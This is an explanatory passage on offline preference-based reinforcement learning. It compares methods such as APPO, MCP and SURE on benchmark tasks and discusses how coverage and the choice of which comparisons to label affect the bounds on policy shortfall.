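| Method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward with a standard offline learner | 49.2% | 50.8% | 2.88 |
| APPO | 53.9% | 56.1% | 2.81 |
| MCP | 48.7% | 53.6% | 2.25 |
| Same offline learner with true rewards | 86.1% | 86.1% | – |

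MCP has the best average rank, but APPO has the higher average success rate. Results vary much more from task to task. With 500 comparisons, the fitted-reward method succeeds 87% of the time on a sweeping task, compared with 27% for APPO and 11% for MCP. When the task is to press a button behind a wall, the fitted-reward method succeeds less than 1% of the time, while APPO and MCP both reach about 64%.

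On the button task, the standard learner reaches 56% with true rewards, and APPO still outperforms it. Better reward estimates can't explain that result, so the way each method trains its policy must matter too. The benchmark shows that these algorithms are practical, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

When Wang and Zhou also removed MCP's reward penalty on a lever-pulling task, the policy made little progress. Varying the penalty's weight over a hundredfold range gave success rates of 86% to 99% on a drawer-opening task, so rough tuning may suffice on easy tasks. On a harder sweeping task, success rates ranged from 20% to 34%. Kang and Oh (2026) say in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* that some existing methods are limited by unstable training and highly variable performance. APPO's success rate on the button task had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points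 across five runs with 500 comparisons.

### Choosing which responses to label

If a developer has many unlabelled responses and a small budget for labels, coverage estimates can help decide which to label. For example, the shop whose agents are usually either good or bad at everything might want to evaluate the policy of always sending the right-and-curt reply. The pessimistic penalty for linear rewards is proportional to C/√N, which is about 0.22 after 1,000 random comparisons. Another 100 random comparisons reduce it only to 0.21. But 100 comparisons of right-and-curt replies with wrong-and-courteous ones reduce it to 0.05, because they directly measure how much more customers value accuracy than politeness. Achieving the same reduction with random comparisons would take about 20,000 more.

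Pace and colleagues analyse a strategy from Shin and colleagues that selects the pair of trajectories with the most uncertain preference for labelling. It measures a pair's uncertainty by finding the two rewards in the confidence set that give the most different probabilities that one trajectory wins. Comparing probabilities instead of rewards steers the selection away from pairs with large reward gaps, whose labels carry little information.

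Their bound on the shortfall has a term for errors in the transition model, which labels don't affect, and a reward term proportional to

α · κ · C_R · sqrt(log(N_G/δ)/N),

where C_R is again a coverage coefficient for the reward class. For random pairs α is 1, and for the most uncertain pairs it is at most 1. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a large saving. Yang et al. (2026), in *OPRIDE*, report that their own method of choosing queries from an offline dataset achieves strong performance with notably fewer of them.

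#### Uncertainty that matters to a good policy

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, choose individual transitions for which to buy a numerical reward. Their analysis assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. With high probability, the shortfall is at most

Γ(dataset) + (2α/(1 − γ)) · sqrt(E_π*[σ²]), where σ² = φᵀΛ^(−1)φ.

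Here π* is the optimal policy, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is now the width of a confidence interval. Λ is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled transitions. The quantity σ serves the same purpose as the linear coverage coefficient but uses feature vectors instead of feature differences.

Labels are most useful where σ is large and a good policy is likely to go. The optimal policy is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, estimates which transitions lead towards states that currently appear valuable. It multiplies this estimate by σ²/(1 + σ²) and labels the transitions with the highest scores.

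In a test with 48 states and known features, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return achievable with all labels, while random selection needed 132. Zhang and colleagues then tested tasks with learned features, where σ is no longer exact. The next table shows the percentage of states they had to label to reach the same 95%.

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
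| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing the most uncertain transitions was barely better than choosing at random. This fits the theory of single-policy coverage, in which uncertainty matters only in the directions that the target policy uses. Each percentage is relative to performance on the same dataset with every label, so the experiment measures how quickly performance approaches that level as labels are added, but not how good that level is.

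#### Directions missing from the pool

Zhang and colleagues' theorem makes part of this limit explicit. The term Γ depends only on the unlabelled dataset, so no choice of labels can reduce it. The reward term also has a floor if the pool lacks a feature direction. Suppose v is a unit vector and every transition in the pool has ⟨v, φ⟩ = 0. Then Λv = λv whichever transitions the developer labels, so

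σ² ≥ ⟨v, φ⟩²/λ

at every transition the optimal policy visits. Labels cannot recover a direction that the unlabelled pool lacks.

Learning from comparisons requires a more varied pool than learning from numerical rewards, because a comparison gives information about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. If every reply in the shop's pool is polite, no comparison can show how much politeness is worth. The original refund data likewise do not cover the accurate × polite direction.

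The remedy is to add new responses. Pace and colleagues' method, Sim-OPRL, asks people to compare trajectories simulated with a learned model of the environment, so its questions aren't limited to stored trajectories. Its usefulness depends on the simulation's accuracy. The shop's task is easier because it can write a reply that is both right and courteous and ask customers to compare it with the others.
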